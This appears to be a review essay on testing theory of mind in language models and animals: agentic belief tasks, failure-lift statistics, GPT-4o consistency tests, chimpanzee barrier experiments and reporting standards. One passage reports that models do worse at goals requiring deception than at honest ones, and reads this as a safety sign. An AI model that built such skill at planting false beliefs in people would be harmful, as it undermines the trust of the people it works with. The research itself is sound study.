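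The true-belief tasks give another reason to keep results separate. The published statistics imply that Claude 3 Haiku achieved 141 of the 160 true-belief goals, compared with 103 for the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Slater and colleagues argue that these goals still require theory of mind, because the player has to make sure that characters see the right events. But a player who lets everyone watch everything will usually meet that requirement without considering who knows what. This habit would explain why Claude 3 Haiku did so well on these tasks but succeeded at only one of the 440 tasks where it had to hide something.

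Slater and colleagues see it as a good sign for safety that false-belief goals are harder than true-belief goals, since this suggests that models are worse at deceptive tasks than at honest ones. They add that the gap is much smaller for GPT-5, which achieved 87.5% of true-belief goals and 79.5% of false-belief goals.

GPT-5 outperformed the online participants, but the comparison needs some caution because the participants were screened and used a different interface. The models worked in text, but people had done badly with text in a pilot, so the researchers gave them a display on which they could drag characters between rooms. Participants also had to pass two practice tasks, with up to five attempts at each.

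### What a failed question predicts

If acting requires everything that answering requires and more, a model that fails the questions should usually fail the action too. Slater and colleagues measure this with normalised failure lift:

Lift = [P(action fails | questions fail) − P(action fails)] / [1 − P(action fails)]

The numerator is the extra chance of failing the action once the model has failed the questions, and the denominator is the largest value this extra chance could take. A lift of 1 means that failing the questions guarantees failing the action, and a lift of 0 means that it makes no difference.

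GPT-5 failed the questions on 74 + 28 = 102 tasks and also failed the action on 28 of these, a rate of 0.2745. Its overall failure rate on actions was (62 + 28) / 440 = 0.2045. Its lift is therefore

(0.2745 − 0.2045) / (1 − 0.2045) = 0.0700 / 0.7955 = 0.088

Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the questions on 85 tasks and the action on 59 of these, a rate of 0.6941. Its overall failure rate was 231 / 440 = 0.5250, so its lift is

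(0.6941 − 0.5250) / (1 − 0.5250) = 0.1691 / 0.4750 = 0.356

The formula simplifies to one minus the ratio of the success rate after failed questions to the overall success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate at acting was 47.5% overall and 30.6% after failed questions, a relative drop of 35.6%. GPT-5's rate was only slightly lower after failed questions, at 72.5% compared with 79.5% overall.

The counts clearly show a link between failed questions and failed actions only for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Slater and colleagues conclude that failed questions predict failed actions fairly well for the middle group of models and that the link no longer holds for GPT-5. If the tasks were independent, a link as strong as Claude Sonnet 4.5's would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The figure is about one in 20 or 25 for GPT-5 and for Gemini (whose lift is 0.320), and about one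 in four for Claude Opus 4.1 (0.149). The tasks are not independent, however, because the 440 consist of 88 goals repeated in five settings. Lift is also unstable when a model hardly ever succeeds, as with Claude 3 Haiku, whose value of −0.111 comes entirely from its one success.

GPT-5 failed the questions on 74 tasks where it had acted successfully, which is still surprising. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks where they act. The strict pass rule may also contribute, because a model fails the questions if it gets one wrong. An agent can also choose the simplest way to bring about a belief when it acts, whereas the questions are about a story someone else wrote.

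The study also concludes that the setting affects models more than people. This is uncertain for false beliefs, because GPT-5's pass rates in the five settings had a standard deviation of about 4 points, which chance alone could produce with 88 tasks per setting. For true beliefs, the standard deviation was about 10 points, more than the roughly 6 that chance would explain.

### Capability or internal model

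A player could achieve many of these goals by showing a character the object, sending the character away, and then moving the object. This recipe is reliable because the characters always obey and otherwise only watch. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out shortcuts. Researchers disagree about whether succeeding this way would count as theory of mind.

Riemer and colleagues treat theory of mind as the ability to adapt well to other agents, however a system does it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar practical aim in human–computer interaction research, where theory of mind is supposed to help computers predict people and adapt to them. Riemer and colleagues argue that requiring an explicit model of minds would make sense only if some behaviour were impossible without one. They point out that reinforcement learning methods can express the same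 behaviours with or without an explicit model.

This shows that a system without a model could behave just as well, but not that training will produce such a system. An agent that has learned a separate response to each familiar kind of partner may match an agent that infers its partners' mental states on every test, then fail with a new kind of partner. Measuring behaviour is enough only if the test covers the partners and situations the agent will meet later.

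Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to people using "theory of mind" for three different claims. The first is that a model gives the same answers as people. The second is that it reaches them by the same computation. The third is that this computation is a theory of how mental states cause actions, which the model runs backwards to infer mental states from actions. Each claim includes the one before it. Most positive evidence supports the first claim, while critics usually test the second by altering familiar stories.

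Hu and colleagues imagine a robot taking the mirror test to show why the first claim doesn't establish the second. In this test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and if it touches its own forehead, it seems to recognise itself. An engineer could program the robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself or that animals pass in the same way.

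A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to minds, as with Ullman's transparent bag, so it can be a mistake to conclude from a failure that the model lacks theory of mind. Hu and colleagues note that people also did worse on altered stories of this kind in a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues, although the models did worse still. If nobody has measured how people do on an altered story, a model's failure on it is weaker evidence against theory of mind than it seems.

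### A test for a coherent model of minds

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) sets the strictest requirement. It defines theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The model must combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, apply in different settings, and give matching results whether it predicts an action or explains one. It doesn't have to resemble a human model, so a system could meet all three conditions while being wrong about people in a consistent way.

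In the first test, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about the contents, which may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open in each of the 243 possible combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Its predictions fitted a rule-based model of human reasoning better than simpler models that leave out beliefs, desires or effort. The test was easy, though, because "the box" is the right answer 85% of the time.

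The second world replaces the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each film is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Every case in one world has a counterpart in the other, so a model with a general theory of mind should give matching answers. GPT-4o's predictions of actions correlated at only 0.48 between the two worlds. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 for both together.

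The two worlds are less alike than Muchovej and colleagues assume. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a container that holds both, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of a mixed film. That person would be sensible to walk past it and wait for a pure action film.

The size of this effect can be calculated from the design. In the fruit world, Jason should choose the distant container in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. A filmgoer who avoids mixed films where possible should choose the later screening in those 4 and in 2 more. A perfectly consistent reasoner who made these predictions would have a correlation of 0.78 between the worlds, not 1. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 is well below that, so the difference between the worlds explains only part of the result.

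Muchovej and colleagues' third test checks whether GPT-4o's inferences and predictions agree within each world. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's choice that he likes oranges, it should predict the same choice when the prompt says that he likes oranges. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement that a single causal model would produce. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated", because a model could use one theory in both directions and make frequent mistakes.

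The study tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to perform similarly, but their results can't show whether the far stronger models of late 2026 have a coherent theory of mind. Their method is more useful than their conclusion because it can reveal inconsistency without assuming that human answers are correct.

### Behaviour rules in animal research

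Psychologists who study animals have argued about the same problem for decades. In experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee was less likely to approach hidden food if a dominant rival had watched someone hide it. The chimpanzee seemed to understand what its rival knew. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) replied that it could have followed a behavioural rule of staying away from food that the rival was facing when someone put it there. Replacing the rival with one that hadn't been present doesn't rule out this explanation, because the rule covers that case too.

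Halina (2015) gives the general form of this argument in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*. A mind reader reasons from a visible situation to a mental state, and from the mental state to behaviour. Anyone who knows both steps also knows which behaviour follows the situation, so a rule that skips the mental state makes the same predictions. Every result is therefore equally likely under both explanations, and more trials of the same kind can't distinguish them.

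Halina replies that this problem affects every theory about things that nobody can observe. When a theory connects two observable events, a critic can always remove the theoretical step and keep the connection. Researchers can still find evidence by varying the situation. Chimpanzees respond in similar ways to a rival whose eyes are closed, one who is facing away and one behind an opaque barrier. These situations look different, but the rival can't see in any of them.

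A critic can add another rule for each situation, but Halina objects that critics add these rules only after they know the results. If the rule-based account makes no prediction about a new situation, the likelihood of success under that account should be 0.5, the same as for a guesser, and a success then favours mind reading.

Simplicity doesn't settle the dispute. *Snipping or Editing?* argues that the rule-based account looks simpler because it removes an intermediate step, but that this step could make the animal's own reasoning simpler. If four signs show that a rival can't see and the rival might then do any of five things, an animal needs 20 rules to connect each sign directly to each action, but only nine links if they all pass through "can't see". In a related argument, summarised in *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015), Clatterbuck compares the models that chimpanzees themselves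 might use and finds an adaptive advantage in those that include mental states.

Povinelli and Vonk wanted a different kind of experiment, adapted from a suggestion by Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee tries on a red bucket that blocks her view and a blue one that she can see through. She then meets people wearing the buckets for the first time, so she can't rely on how people in buckets usually behave. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she must be using her own experience to work out what that person can see.

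In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran a version of this test with 47 apes, reported in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Some apes first learned that a new barrier was opaque at close range, and others learned that it was see-through, though the two kinds looked identical from a distance. The apes then watched a video in which an actor saw an object go into a box and hid behind the barrier while someone took the object away. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object, while those that knew it as see-through showed no such preference.

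The barrier experiment addresses a weakness in an earlier experiment, *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), where apes might have used the rule that people search where they last saw something. Both groups in the barrier experiment watched the same actions, so a rule about actions alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

This evidence is modest, however. Only 30 of the apes looked at either box during the crucial seconds. A difference in looking time this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and there was no difference in where the apes looked first. Kano and colleagues also accept that the apes may have learned that the barrier blocks a line of sight, without attributing an experience of seeing to the actor. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result from a similar test,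 so an animal can be sensitive to others' behaviour and still fail.

Tests of language models need the same kind of variation. In NCP-ExploreToM, characters miss an event only by being somewhere else when it happens. A stronger test would also have them fall asleep, receive a message in a language they can't read, or join a call after the announcement. In an equivalent of the bucket test, A would use two similar chat channels and discover that one of them silently drops attachments. B would then send C the new time as an attachment in that channel. If A realises that C doesn't have the new time, A has applied its own experience to C's position.

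Researchers can also look inside an open model, which gives them evidence that animal psychologists lack. Prakash and colleagues changed a model's answers about characters' beliefs by copying activations between stories. This kind of experiment can show whether the model uses a direct rule or relies on an internal record of the belief, at least for the stories tested.

### What a report should disclose

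A report should first identify which claim it makes: that an agent behaves well, that it uses beliefs about others, or that it has a particular kind of internal model. It should also describe a result that would have counted against the claim. The other details depend on the design, but most studies need the following:

| What to disclose | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Who could see or receive what, and how the researchers derived the answer key | Whether the reference beliefs are right |
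| The number of belief-critical decisions, and how many templates they come from | How much independent evidence there is |
| How the researchers chose the tasks, and which models' results influenced the choice | Whether the scores apply to other tasks |
| Model versions, dates, prompts, and limits on reasoning and messages | Whether the comparison was fair |
| The timing and format of probes, and whether the agent saw them during the task | Whether the questions could have changed its behaviour |
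| Counts for passing both tests, either one, or neither | Whether correct answers go with correct actions |
| Runs per task, missing answers and default moves | Whether luck or software faults affected the scores |
| The scores of simple scripts and of the agent with correct beliefs supplied | Whether the task needs belief tracking, and what else it needs |
| Rules for coding traces, and how often raters agreed | Whether someone else would read the traces in the same way |

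Hu and colleagues add that researchers should list the other abilities a task requires, such as following a long text or reasoning about physical objects, and include a control for them. They also recommend measuring people's performance instead of assuming it is perfect. A report should then describe who these people were, how the researchers screened them, and whether they used the same interface as the models.

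Their preference for open models addresses a different problem. A company can train a closed model on the questions it got wrong, which would raise its score without changing how it reasons. A fixed open model avoids this, and later researchers can test exactly the same system.

Publishing individual results helps most when an interpretation turns out to be doubtful. The four counts from Slater and colleagues show how little evidence lies behind some of the lift values. Muchovej and colleagues put their prompts, code and data online, so other researchers can check how much of the low correlation between fruit and films comes from the mixed films.
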